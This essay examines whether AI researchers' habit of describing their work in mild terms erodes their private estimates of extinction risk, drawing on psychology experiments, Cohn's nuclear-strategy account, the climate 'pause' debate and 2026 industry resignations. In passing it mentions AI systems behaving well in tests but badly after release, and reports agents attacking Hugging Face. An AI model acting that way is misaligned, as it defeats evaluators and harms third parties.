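If self-persuasion is at work, a strategic reason for the letter should protect her beliefs less than it would under dissonance or shared-reality theory. Debaters' views still shift towards the side they argue, even though they know it was assigned at random and are arguing to win.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Echterhoff and colleagues that speakers who slanted a description for money did not later misremember the original. The reason may be that those speakers only had to reword an essay they had just read, while debaters had to come up with their own reasons. Experimenters could test this by paying some people to reword a description and others to invent arguments about it.

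The effect of a single letter would probably be small. In the debating study, people arguing opposite sides differed by 7.2 points, so arguing a side moved a typical debater by perhaps 3.5 points. A fall from 54% to 50.5% multiplies the odds by about 0.87. If the letter did the same to our researcher's odds, her p(doom) would fall from 10% to 8.8%. This probably overestimates the effect on someone who has held her view for years, since most debaters were answering questions they had never considered before that weekend. Melnikoff and Strohminger describe beliefs about a person's true self as highly stable, but their participants had only just read about Harrison.

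She would run the same risk in the opposite direction if she spent a week on a grant application about why extinction is likely. Spamann's results suggest that reminding herself she was only acting as an advocate won't help much in either case. The exercise that worked for Babcock's negotiators would probably help more. After sending the letter, she could write a page on why its three reasons might fail, for instance because a system could behave well in tests and badly after release.

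## Whether small shifts last and add up over a career

If writing one rebuttal letter lowers our researcher's p(doom) by about a percentage point, the change hardly matters by itself. But she will write many letters and give many talks, and the hypothesis is that mainstream vocabulary lowers belief gradually. Most experiments so far measured people once, within about an hour of a single exposure. The total effect over ten years depends on how much of each shift remains when the next one occurs.

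### A model of accumulation

Let s be the amount by which one presentation shifts a person's belief, and r the fraction of the accumulated shift that survives until the next presentation. The total shift just after each presentation is then:

- after the first, s
- after the second, s + rs
- after the third, s + rs + r²s

As long as r is below 1, the total levels off at s/(1 − r). Similarly, if someone tips a bucket of water into a leaky bath every hour, the level rises until the bath leaks one bucketful an hour.

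Percentages are awkward for this sum because repeatedly subtracting five points eventually gives a negative probability. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, avoid this problem. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 20% probability means odds of 1 to 4, so the log-odds are ln(0.25), or about −1.39.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for AI researchers. Suppose a colleague of our researcher starts with a p(doom) of 20%. Assume that p(doom)s in his field have a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, and that each presentation lowers his log-odds by a quarter of that, so s = 0.375. (A quarter of a standard deviation is roughly the gap that opened between the two sides in the debating experiments.) His first presentation lowers his log-odds from −1.39 to −1.76, which is a p(doom) of about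 15%.

| Presentations so far | p(doom) just after the latest one, if r = 0 | If r = 0.5 | If r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | 12% | 11% |
| 5 | 15% | 11% | 5% |
| 10 | 15% | 11% | 2% |
| Long run | 15% | 11% | 0.6% |

If r = 0, his estimate of the chance of extinction returns to 20% before every talk. If r = 0.5, it falls by about nine points in total, nearly all of them by his fifth talk. If r = 0.9, he ends up thinking extinction very improbable, although no talk shifts his estimate more than the first one did. The size of the bias the hypothesis predicts therefore depends heavily on r.

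The value of r also depends on how often he speaks. If any shift loses half its size in a month, monthly talks give r = 0.5, while weekly talks give r of about 0.85 and a long-run p(doom) of about 2%. To get r = 0.9 from monthly talks, a shift would need to take more than six months to lose half its size.

No published study appears to have measured how much of a shift in belief lasts from one talk to the next, either for AI researchers or for anyone else who repeatedly describes the same work. Measuring this would require asking the same speakers what they believe right after one talk and again just before the next, over many months, and comparing them with similar people who described their work differently.

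### Why simple addition probably overstates the total

In the model, the hundredth talk moves him as much as the first. If no shift faded, 100 talks would lower his log-odds by 37.5 and leave his p(doom) below one in ten quadrillion. Giving talks doesn't make people that certain, so either the shifts fade or later talks produce smaller ones.

The shifts probably get smaller over time, because self-persuasion depends on thinking up arguments, and by his fortieth talk the researcher is mostly reusing old slides. If the second talk moved him half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, 100 talks would bring his risk estimate to about 3.5% if none of the shift faded, and any fading would leave it higher.

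The starting value of s is probably too large as well, because a typical debater moved by only about half the gap between the two sides. Halving s raises the long-run figure for r = 0.9 from 0.6% to about 4%.

His belief may also meet more resistance the further it moves. At 15% he can still agree with his friends about most things, but at 2% he would disagree with them, and they would presumably remind him of the arguments that once persuaded him. An old forecast or a frightening test result could also pull him back. In the model, this pull is a constant fraction of the shift, but that fraction could easily rise as the shift grows.

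Some shifts might last longer than this suggests because of the saying-is-believing effect. If a speaker misremembers a test log as less alarming than it was and never rereads it, her memory may go uncorrected. She would then base every later estimate on that mistaken memory.

### How long the shifts last

The experiments described above had mixed results on whether the effects last. Some debaters still leaned towards their assigned side the next day, and Higgins and Rholes found biased recall after two weeks, but Pinelli and colleagues detected no effect after one week. Freedman's boys, who obeyed a mild threat and left the robot alone, were still avoiding it about six weeks later. But that result is about the boys' behaviour, and they had said nothing about the robot that could have persuaded them.

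Better evidence that people can lastingly change their own views by arguing for a position comes from work on eating disorders. Stice, Marti and colleagues (2008), in *Dissonance and Healthy Weight Eating Disorder Prevention Programs*, followed 481 adolescent girls who were unhappy with their bodies. Some, chosen at random, spent a few group sessions criticising the ideal of thinness in essays, discussions and role-plays. Two to three years later, these girls still had fewer problems and accepted the ideal less than girls who had only filled in questionnaires.

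These girls came up with the arguments themselves, more than once, so the trial resembles a career of giving talks more than an essay about tuition fees does. They were also assigned at random, so the result can't be due to less worried girls choosing to argue against thinness. The trial shows that shifts from a few hours of speaking can sometimes last for years.

But the girls argued against the belief that the programme was meant to change, and most of them presumably wanted to lose it. A comparable AI researcher would be miserable about her fear of extinction and spend several afternoons with sympathetic colleagues listing reasons to give it up. Someone who writes about stop signs is neither arguing against that fear nor trying to lose it.

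### Repeating a statement

Psychologists have studied repetition mostly through the illusory truth effect, the finding that people rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (2021), Hassan and Barber showed people trivia statements up to 27 times. Truth ratings rose with repetition, but the second exposure produced the biggest increase and each later one added less. The increase was roughly logarithmic. The total effect of a series of talks would grow in a similar way if the second talk had half the effect of the first, the third had a third, and so on.

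In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) tested for the effect immediately and after a day, a week and a month. It shrank as the interval grew but was still present after a month. A month is a realistic gap between talks, so this gives some support for an r above zero and well below 1.

In both studies, people read other people's statements on subjects few of them can have had opinions about. Composing a sentence for an audience might have a stronger effect than reading one, or a weaker effect if the speaker knows why she chose her words. Repetition makes the repeated statement seem truer, so it would lower our researcher's p(doom) only if she kept saying or hearing that extinction is unlikely. If she reads a safety forum every evening, she probably sees the opposite claim more often.

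*Effects of repeated expressions on attitude extremity* (Downing, Judd and Brauer, 1992) found that people who repeatedly expressed an attitude came to hold it more extremely. They were stating views they already held, so the result doesn't show what happens to beliefs a speaker doesn't mention.

### Learning to speak like a nuclear strategist

No experiment has followed speakers for a career, but a few people have described how a professional language affected them. The best-known account is by the social scientist Carol Cohn, who attended a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons with 47 other college teachers in the summer of 1984, then stayed for a year at a university centre for defence technology and arms control. She wanted to know how likeable, decent men could calmly discuss nuclear war. *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) describes how she began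 to think as they did.

The strategists called the deaths of civilians "collateral damage" and the bombing of cities "countervalue attacks". Cohn at first kept speaking plain English, but the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded, however well informed her questions were, so she learned the jargon. This got her into long and interesting discussions, but she found she could no longer say what she cared about. Anyone who used the word "peace" sounded like an activist, and the nearest acceptable term was "strategic stability", which refers to a balance of weapons.

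She also had trouble keeping her concerns in mind when she wasn't speaking. She could talk about nuclear weapons for days without once thinking about the people they would burn. The more she used the language, she wrote, "the less frightened I was of nuclear war". She thought the language's abstraction gave her distance, that mastering it made her feel in control, and that it described war from the point of view of the people who launch the missiles.

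Some of the words also belonged to a theory that left people out. Cohn gives the example of an argument that two countries with single-warhead missiles would have no reason to strike first. An attacker would need about two missiles to destroy one of the enemy's, so it would end up with fewer missiles and therefore be "worse off" than the country it had just bombed. Cohn could follow this only once she noticed that the theory counted missiles. She doubted that replacing "collateral damage" with "mass murder" would help much, since the theory would still be about missiles.

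AI researchers could do something similar with benchmarks. If a model now misreads 2% of test images instead of 4%, its developers can call it twice as reliable, and they may be right. A researcher who works with that figure every day might come to think of it as a measure of how safe AI is, although it doesn't indicate what a much more capable system would do. On Cohn's account, the risk would come from adopting the benchmark as the measure of danger, whether the researcher called her work "robustness" or "preventing extinction".

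Cohn's account is good evidence that a person can notice such a change in herself, even if she is on guard against it. It is weaker evidence that private belief, as defined here, falls. She reports less fear and less attention to the victims, but doesn't estimate the probability of nuclear war before or after her year. Her argument that the language lets its speakers avoid the victims' point of view applies however likely they think a war is.

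She comes closest to reporting a change of belief when she discusses the assumptions behind the theory. She writes that she didn't consciously believe a "surgically clean" nuclear strike was possible, but used reasoning that depended on it. At other times she felt pleased with an insight about arms control, then realised she had known it before she arrived. She thought she had forgotten it "at least functionally, if not absolutely". An AI researcher might similarly put the risk at 10% when asked, yet plan her work as though every failure could be patched after release.

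The timing doesn't fit a slow build-up either. Cohn says that within a few weeks she stopped noticing things she had found remarkable. After a day or two absorbed in some doctrine, she would suddenly step back, aghast. This looks more like a shift that arrives quickly, levels off and partly reverses than one that grows for years. She evidently kept her critical judgement, since she published a fierce attack on the strategists' way of thinking.

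Cohn's testimony also can't separate the effect of the language from the effects of everything that came with it. During the same period she attended lectures, heard arguments from clever people she liked, ate lunch beside prominent political figures and enjoyed being an insider. She says the thrill didn't come only from the words. Any of these experiences might have made her less frightened, and some of what she learned may have given her good reason to be less frightened.

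Cohn was also an unusual witness because she arrived as a critic and was studying the language's effect. A strategist who had changed completely might have nothing to report. In a footnote, she mentions interviews in which Steven Kull found that some strategists knew, at least some of the time, that their models didn't match the real world. They justified using the models by saying that other people believed in them. If so, people can speak such a language professionally and keep some of their doubts.

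Later writers have mostly not tried to measure what Cohn described. *The Limiting Language of Nuclear Strategists* (2023), a post on the politics blog Lawyers, Guns and Money, complains that people often cite her article but have done little further analysis. *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals—Revisited* (Larkin, 2025) summarises Cohn as arguing that the language let strategists put off grappling with the deadly consequences. That doesn't imply their beliefs changed, since people can put off thinking about something they still believe.

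### Climate scientists and the "pause"

Unlike Cohn, who deliberately learned the language of people she disagreed with, climate scientists may have picked up a word from their opponents without meaning to. The Earth's surface warmed more slowly for about 15 years after 1998, an exceptionally hot year, and people who rejected mainstream climate science said that global warming had "paused". Scientists then began publishing papers about the "pause" or "hiatus". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, discussed it in its 2013 report.

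In 2015 the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky, the historian Naomi Oreskes and three colleagues argued that this was an example of what they called seepage. Lewandowsky's summary, *Seepage*, on the blog Shaping Tomorrow's World, gives two criteria. Scientists must have adopted language or assumptions that came from outside science or from a few dissenters, and these must depart from earlier scientific practice without good evidence or theory to justify the change. He and his colleagues proposed three ways in which it might happen:

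- Stereotype threat: scientists whom critics call alarmists play down the danger to avoid fitting the description.
- Pluralistic ignorance: a minority gets so much publicity that people in the majority think they are outnumbered, and keep quiet.
- The third-person effect: people expect persuasive messages to work on others, and underestimate how far the messages work on them.

The first two could change what scientists say without changing what they believe. Only the third requires a change of mind, and it works through hearing the critics' arguments. A safety researcher who reads a hundred reviews dismissing extinction risk might be swayed this way, but her own use of the word "robustness" would not be the cause.

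Lewandowsky and his colleagues examined more than 40 studies of the slowdown in warming, according to Inside Climate News' *Climate Denial Takes a Toll on Scientists—and Science*. Their main evidence was that scientists had treated fast and slow warming differently. In the 15 years up to 2007, the planet had warmed faster than its long-term trend, and by a wider margin than it later fell short. Yet scientists had not produced a comparable set of papers on why it was warming so quickly.

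They did not think these studies were wrong. Lewandowsky wrote that all of them supported the view that greenhouse gases cause warming, and that they had taught scientists more about why temperatures vary from decade to decade. But he objected that the studies had made an ordinary fluctuation look like a problem for climate science. One paper, for example, described the slowdown as "challenging the prevailing view" that human activity causes warming.

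Richard Betts, a climate scientist at Britain's Met Office, doubted that any of his colleagues actually thought the "pause" in global warming was a fundamental challenge. Lewandowsky, in *Voices from the climate community on "seepage"*, replied that they framed it as one "even if they don't actually believe that". The "pause" is therefore a poor example of vocabulary changing private belief, because by Lewandowsky's own account scientists could adopt their critics' framing and still believe what the critics denied.

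The same post quotes Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist who had been attacked for his public statements. He said he couldn't help thinking that the attacks caused him to "water down what I say". This is useful evidence about stated belief from someone who noticed the pressure, but he didn't say that he had become less worried about the climate.

Betts questioned whether seepage had happened at all. Commenting on a blog post that criticised him (Sou, 2015, *Seeps and SCAMS Part III*), he said he could find no evidence that scientists had worked differently because of it, "just supposition". Nobody had traced the words "pause" and "hiatus" back to see who used them first. He also pointed to other reasons for the new research. For instance, governments increasingly wanted forecasts for the next decade so they could plan for a changing climate. Lewandowsky agreed that they did but thought this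 was irrelevant to seepage. It is relevant to what caused the research, because scientists might have studied the slowdown to meet that demand even if no critic had mentioned it.

Other scientists defended the slowdown as a legitimate subject for research. In *Making sense of the early-2000s warming slowdown*, Fyfe, Meehl and colleagues (2016) argued that the evidence contradicted claims that the slowdown lacked a sound scientific basis. According to a post of the same name on the blog Climate Lab Book, they were responding mainly to two papers, one of them by Lewandowsky and colleagues. In an article the year before, Lewandowsky, Risbey and Oreskes had argued that there was never a hiatus. Betts took a middle position. In a post quoted in Climate Home News' *Leading UK climate modeller Richard Betts talks uncertainty, the warming 'hiatus'*, he said he thought surface warming had slowed,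 but that it was "not a big deal in long term".

When Lewandowsky and others returned to the subject in 2018, Betts objected to their accusation that climate scientists had confused the public. He said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to research claiming 'pause' in global temperature increase never existed* (2018) that research done in good faith that increases understanding should be valued on its own merits.

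These replies weaken the case that seepage of language distorted anyone's judgement, because if the slowdown was real and worth explaining, scientists who studied it may simply have been following the evidence. They don't rule out the seepage itself, since sound research can still use a misleading name. The history Betts asked for could show whether "pause" appeared on sceptics' blogs before it appeared in journals. Testing whether the word changed beliefs would have required asking climate scientists privately, before and after they adopted it, how much warming they expected by 2100.

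Our researcher could show the same pattern. After several reviewers have called her concerns science fiction, she might begin her next paper with "Although extinction scenarios remain speculative", borrowing a word from her critics, perhaps without noticing. A historian could establish the borrowing from her papers, but not whether she still gives extinction a 10% chance.

### Erring on the side of least drama

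Scientists may also understate danger without pressure from critics. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) reviewed comparisons between the IPCC's projections and later observations. The IPCC's 2001 report projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006. None of the IPCC's projections had allowed for greenhouse gases from melting permafrost, which holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

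The IPCC's first report overestimated the rise in both temperature and sea level, and later temperature projections were about right. But in the later reports, Brysse and colleagues found more underestimates than overestimates. They suggested that scientists value restraint and therefore demand stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. They called this "erring on the side of least drama", and suggested that fear of being called alarmist might contribute. They accepted that there could be other explanations, such as projections tending to lag behind changes in the climate system.

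A scientist who demands more evidence for alarming conclusions may hold milder beliefs and publish milder projections. In that case her caution produces both, and publishing the projections isn't what made her beliefs milder.

The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, called the evidence for the idea "weak tea". He thought the examples showed that scientists prefer what they can calculate to what they can only describe. They may have left rapid ice loss out of a projection because they couldn't model it well, rather than because it was frightening. He also pointed out that some scientists willingly make dramatic predictions. Two had forecast the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice by extending a curve, and critics, including Schmidt, objected because the forecast had no physical basis.

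Schmidt also noticed that the idea is hard to refute, since reticent scientists won't admit to being reticent. Interviews with AI scientists would have the same problem. Someone who said that mild language had changed her mind would support the hypothesis, but someone who denied it would apparently support it too, because she might not have noticed the change. The argument about climate scientists has continued, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published *Is scientific reticence hindering climate understanding?* in 2025.

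A reader signing as "stefan" replied to Schmidt with three reasons to take reticence seriously. Scientists have always lived in a stable world and may find it hard to believe that it could change greatly. Those who make alarming statements risk ridicule from colleagues and public attacks. And a large group writing a report together tends to settle on what everyone can accept.

Only the first of these concerns private belief, and it has nothing to do with vocabulary. The third could produce a mild document even if none of its writers held back their views. Suppose three AI researchers with p(doom)s of 2%, 10% and 40% write a joint report. They may agree on "a risk that deserves further study", which all three believe, without any of them changing their p(doom).

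## Strategic presentation: changing the words and keeping the belief

A doctor about to give a child an injection says it will be "a little scratch", then tells the trainee beside her the gauge of the needle and how to avoid the nerve. She may say "a little scratch" thousands of times in her career, but nobody expects that to change what she knows about needles. Most people adjust their words to their audience every day. Someone going through a divorce describes it differently to a lawyer than to a seven-year-old, and still remembers why the marriage ended.

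If researchers are like the doctor, years of saying "robustness" don't change their p(doom). Knowing why she chose her words should give a researcher some protection against changing her own belief, as it seems to have done for the speakers who slanted their descriptions for money. She should have less protection if she has to invent arguments against her own view.

The doctor also sees the needle every time and goes back to the technical description several times a day. A researcher may have neither advantage. Nobody has seen AI cause an extinction, and a researcher whose supervisor, reviewers and friends all talk about robustness could go months without describing her work in any other way. It is probably easier to keep a belief hidden from one audience if you can share it with another, as Hendrycks did when he discussed catastrophe openly on the Effective Altruism Forum.

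### Kuran on hidden views and the next generation

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran gave the best-known account of people who say one thing and think another. Econlib's *the prevalence of preference falsification* quotes the book's definition of a private preference as what a person would express without social pressures. Preference falsification means choosing to express a different preference.

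One of Kuran's main examples is communist Eastern Europe, where millions of people publicly supported governments they disliked. Some even denounced dissidents they privately admired. Kuran attributed the speed with which the governments fell in 1989 partly to this hidden discontent. If he was right, many people kept their private opinions through decades of insincere speech. But they had daily reminders of what they disliked, such as empty shops, whereas nothing in a researcher's day reminds her that AI might cause extinction.

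A researcher who talks about robustness and leaves out extinction is self-censoring, which Kuran distinguishes from preference falsification because it involves keeping quiet rather than actively pretending. A p(doom) is also a belief about what will happen rather than a preference, and Kuran has a separate term, knowledge falsification, for misrepresenting what one knows. He thinks the two kinds of falsification usually go together. A politician who secretly opposes trade quotas, for example, can't convince anyone that he supports them unless he also produces facts and arguments in their favour. Producing arguments seems to be what shifted the debaters' beliefs, so a thorough pretence may change the pretender's own opinion more than silence would.

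Kuran was more interested in what happens to everyone else. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies* summarises his view that "unthinkable" thoughts may eventually become "unthought". People can think hard about only a few subjects, and for the rest they rely on what others say in public. If those who know the objections to a policy never voice them, the objections drop out of public discussion and younger people never learn them.

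Suppose ten researchers in a department each have a p(doom) of 10% and never mention it at work. Whenever one retires, the department hires a former student who has heard only about stop signs and has a p(doom) of 1%. The department's average falls to 5.5% after five retirements and 1% after ten, even though none of the original researchers changed their minds and none of the new ones are hiding their beliefs.

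This would be an important effect of mainstream vocabulary, but it isn't the one in the hypothesis. The students hold milder beliefs because they heard less of the evidence, not because of the words they use themselves. The fall in the average is a selection effect. However, to someone who surveyed the department once a decade, it would look the same as if researchers had become less worried by using milder words.

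Kuran expected this sort of forgetting mainly where people depend on others for their knowledge, and less where they can judge from experience. That makes beliefs about p(doom) a good candidate. He also thought forgetting was less likely where some dissenters keep talking, and dissenters never stopped talking about AI risk. A student in 2016 could have read Bostrom in a weekend, but she might still have wondered why, if he was right, none of her teachers had ever mentioned the risk.

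### Is tactical moderation a form of lying?

In October 2023 a quarrel broke out among people worried about AI over how many of them were hiding their views. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023), in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, wrote that they had talked to members of the AI safety community, investors and politicians about halting progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Too many, they said, reasoned as follows:

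1. It would be great if AGI progress stopped, but that isn't feasible.
2. So I will argue for something feasible.
3. If I express a belief that sounds too extreme, people will take my feasible proposal less seriously.
4. So I will be tactical in what I say, without telling outright lies.

Leahy and Alfour replied that hiding one's beliefs in ways that predictably mislead people is lying, whatever the intention. Their main example was support for responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise to meet safety conditions before they build more powerful systems. They claimed that many supporters privately thought all AGI progress should stop, and that politicians had concluded from the supporters' silence that hardly anyone held this view.

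If Leahy and Alfour's account is accurate, it is evidence for strategic presentation, because the people they describe moderated their words but still held the extreme view. However, the account is secondhand and comes from campaigners who wanted allies to speak up. And when Leahy and Alfour pressed people to state their supposed belief in public, most "fumbled", and "not that rarely" it turned out that they wanted to keep racing. Some of those who claimed to have a hidden fear may have overstated it, lost it, or never had it.

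Paul Christiano, whose silence Leahy and Alfour had called the loudest, answered that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. He said he often pointed out that risk would be lower if the world could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly, and usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult. A colleague at the Alignment Research Center objected to the accusation of bad faith, because once people treat someone's words as calculated, they can no longer take anything that person says at face value. This also makes private belief hard to study, since a researcher accused of hiding her p(doom) can't clear herself by stating it.

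Another commenter disputed what the accused believed. He put his own p(doom) at about 35%, though he said his numbers were not well considered, and thought many of the accused expected measures short of a pause to bring the risk below 10%. They might have been recommending exactly what they thought best. Policy proposals are a poor guide to someone's p(doom), because a person can give extinction a high probability and still oppose a halt, for instance because she thinks a less careful country would take the lead.

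Others thought the definition of lying was too broad. One commenter took iron supplements once a week and never mentioned it in brief conversations. This predictably left people with a false belief about him, but he didn't think it made him a liar. However, people who discuss AI policy with an expert expect her to say if she thinks AI might kill them, and they have no such expectation about supplements.

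Eli Tyre agreed with most of the post but described the behaviour more mildly. He had recently talked to a number of people in or near AI policy while evaluating a grant. His impression was that many of them said things they believed but left out other beliefs that sounded too weird. For example, they might argue for regulation because terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons, without mentioning that they were more worried about AI itself. He would call it a lie only if they understated the risk of an AI takeover when asked directly. He guessed that many of them would understate it, but said he had no specific evidence.

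The commenters then tried to find an example, and couldn't agree on one. At a Senate hearing, Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, had answered a question about apocalyptic risks from AI by saying he didn't know. One commenter suggested this would be a lie by Tyre's standard. Another watched the recording and thought Matheny had been asked when such dangers might arrive, and had answered honestly. A third thought he had avoided the question. They all had the same video, but couldn't determine from it whether he was hiding a belief or was unsure.

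### Nate Soares's case for speaking plainly

By 2025 the debate had shifted from whether mild wording was honest to whether it was effective. Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he described a dinner where he urged his companions to tell an elected official what they really feared. The strongest warning they managed was that AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence killing everyone, perhaps starting within three years.

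Soares also reported how early readers responded to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. He admitted that most elected officials and most people working in AI had declined to comment, so the praise came from a self-selected group.

His other example was SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be more explicit about extinction, but they weren't, and the governor vetoed the bill. One drafter concluded that an even milder bill might have passed. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken the bill for an attempt to protect big companies from competition, because people who expected everyone to die would surely ask for more than annual reports. He acknowledged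 that the veto fitted both views.

In the discussion under his post, Soares proposed that many people confuse "I'd be uncomfortable saying this" with "this would go over badly". If so, some of what researchers call strategy may be embarrassment. But a researcher who wrongly fears that reviewers would laugh at her can still explain her mild wording by that fear, and the explanation protects her private belief as long as she accepts it.

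Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, defended fitting the pitch to the listener. He agreed that people shouldn't sound ashamed of their concerns, but thought it a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't share it. He also thought a stronger version of SB 1047 would have been less likely to pass. When he talks about AI, he tries to signal that "AI is a huge deal" is easier to accept than the idea that AI might want to take our stuff. He tells his listeners both claims and adjusts the order and tone. A researcher who does this still states her p(doom), so she leaves out little that she could later forget.

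Another commenter complained that even the *AI 2027* forecasters use sanitised language. *AI 2027* includes a month-by-month account of how AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon, yet in interviews the forecasters say things like "it could move against humans". Since they had already published their fears in great detail, their euphemisms evidently didn't come from milder beliefs and hadn't, at least by then, stopped them from describing the worst case.

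### Moderate work and moderate beliefs

A couple of months later, Shlegeris considered how such work affects a person's thinking. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025), he contrasted "radicals", who campaign for costly restrictions on AI, with "moderates" like himself, who try to persuade AI companies to adopt cheap safety measures. He agreed with a criticism he had often heard, that moderates become too friendly to the companies. But he thought moderates also had a big advantage in their well-informed audience, because company staff notice if he bluffs about AI. Radicals mostly address people who can't check what they say, so they have less reason to get the details right.

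Shlegeris himself does moderate work while holding an immoderate belief. In the same post, he describes AI companies as full of intelligent, often well-meaning people and as "thoughtlessly lumbering towards the destruction of the world". He works outside the companies and warned that working inside them poses substantial risks to a person's judgement.

Yudkowsky replied that moderates are selected for believing "nice-sounding moderate things". He pointed to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, where one well-known report had put the median date for AGI at around 2050 and another the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. He thought people held such opinions because doing so let them fit in with a group that considered those opinions reasonable. Other commenters corrected his summary of the second report, and one pointed out that a person can adopt moderate strategies without having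 moderate beliefs. Another then asked how else anyone would arrive at moderate beliefs about AI.

Both men describe something other than the effect of vocabulary. If Shlegeris changes his mind after a company engineer finds a hole in his argument, he has learned from evidence. If a funder's circle contains only people with a p(doom) of 5% because nobody else feels comfortable at its parties, that is a selection effect. Finding that moderates have lower p(doom)s than radicals wouldn't show which of these had happened, or whether talking moderately had changed anyone's beliefs.

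### Coxon, Hubinger and the letter of 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of training research there and at OpenAI. In posts reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

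Within minutes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, though he thought the risk from present models was low. Samuel Marks, another senior safety researcher at the company, said much the same and stressed that he was speaking for himself, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’*. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter that year called *Pacing the Frontier*.

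Coxon has given the most direct testimony so far that AI researchers are more worried about risk than they say in public. But colleagues who knew he was frightened may have played up their own fears when they spoke to him privately, just as they played them down for reporters. In International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he says that "endgame" and "crunch time" are literal quotes from people at Anthropic, but someone with almost any p(doom) could use either phrase.

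He also wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes, while many at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized" them. He doesn't say whether the OpenAI staff had once been more worried, and many may have joined without much concern.

Knowing what a person said earlier helps show whether their belief survived. Hubinger seems to have been open about his beliefs for years. In the 2023 argument over Leahy and Alfour's post, a commenter who was almost certainly Hubinger wrote that he would press a magic button to stop all AGI progress for 50 years if he had one. He thought scientists should say plainly that AI could be catastrophic, but need not all call for a pause. His belief has evidently lasted, but he is a poor test of whether a belief can survive the use of mild language, because he hasn't used much of it.

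Christiano also has a longer public record. In 2023 a campaign group drove a truck around London's Parliament Square playing a video in which he gave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover and about a 50% chance of doom overall. In September 2026, the week of Coxon's resignation, he joined OpenAI's board. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes him as writing that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to permanently lose control of it, and that most people could then die. He sounds at least as worried as before, but this statement can't be compared directly with his earlier estimates because he doesn't say how likely people are to build superintelligence without that alignment.

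Coxon's resignation posts don't include a probability estimate from before he entered the industry. He joined Anthropic partly for its reputation for safety, so he probably had some concern by then, but he may have become much more frightened during his four months there. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, which he called a warning shot. Hubinger also said that AI was starting to improve itself faster than Anthropic had expected. An outburst of alarm in September could therefore reflect long-held beliefs or new ones.

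The letter is even harder to interpret. Its signatories stated a belief without giving a number, and they might want a slower pace because they fear cyberattacks or unemployment. Comparing the letter with their earlier papers and talks could show how many had used milder words before, but not what they were thinking at the time.

### Why the people who speak out can't show how common this is

If Coxon reports his colleagues correctly, someone can talk mildly to the press and stay afraid. His account doesn't show how common this is. A researcher whose p(doom) fell from 10% to 1% over a decade of robustness talks may not have noticed the change, and if she did, she probably thinks she has become more sensible. She has no hidden belief to reveal and won't resign over the change, so newspapers won't report it.

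The numbers below are invented. They describe 1,000 researchers who all began with a p(doom) of 10% and then used mainstream vocabulary for ten years.

| | If beliefs mostly survive | If beliefs mostly soften |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who still have a p(doom) of 10% | 900 | 300 |
| Share of those who speak out | 2% | 6% |
| Researchers who speak out | 18 | 18 |

The public would hear from 18 worried researchers in either case. To tell the two cases apart, it would need to know how readily worried people speak, which changes with the news. Kuran suggested that people have different thresholds for revealing an unpopular view, and that each person who speaks makes it easier for the next. Hubinger's reply to Coxon, followed by Marks's, looks a little like this. Kuran also thought that hiding a view is more painful the further it is from what one has to say in public. So those who speak are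 likely to be the most frightened, and a colleague who privately believes in a 3% risk may never speak up.

Kuran observed that after a revolution, people who had been content under the old regime have a reason to claim that they had always opposed it. Similarly, if it has become acceptable for AI researchers to fear extinction, some of those who say in 2026 that they have been privately worried for years will be overstating how worried they were.

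### The charge that companies exaggerate the danger

According to Axios, many people took Hubinger's post for a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing, rather than a long-delayed admission. The post came weeks before a stock-market flotation that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. People who suspected marketing reasoned that a product that might end the world must be very powerful. Fear might also bring in regulation that only large companies can afford to comply with. J.D. Vance, in a remark that Soares quotes, said that regulating AI would "entrench the tech incumbents that we actually have".

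Coxon doesn't fit this theory well. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that employees had to stay six months before any of their shares vested, and he left after four, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Hubinger still works at Anthropic, but a share prospectus would be an odd place to say that the company has no plan for controlling its future products. The fears also predate the flotation. Axios notes that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10–20%, and Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%. Amodei, who gave no probability in his 2016 interview, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

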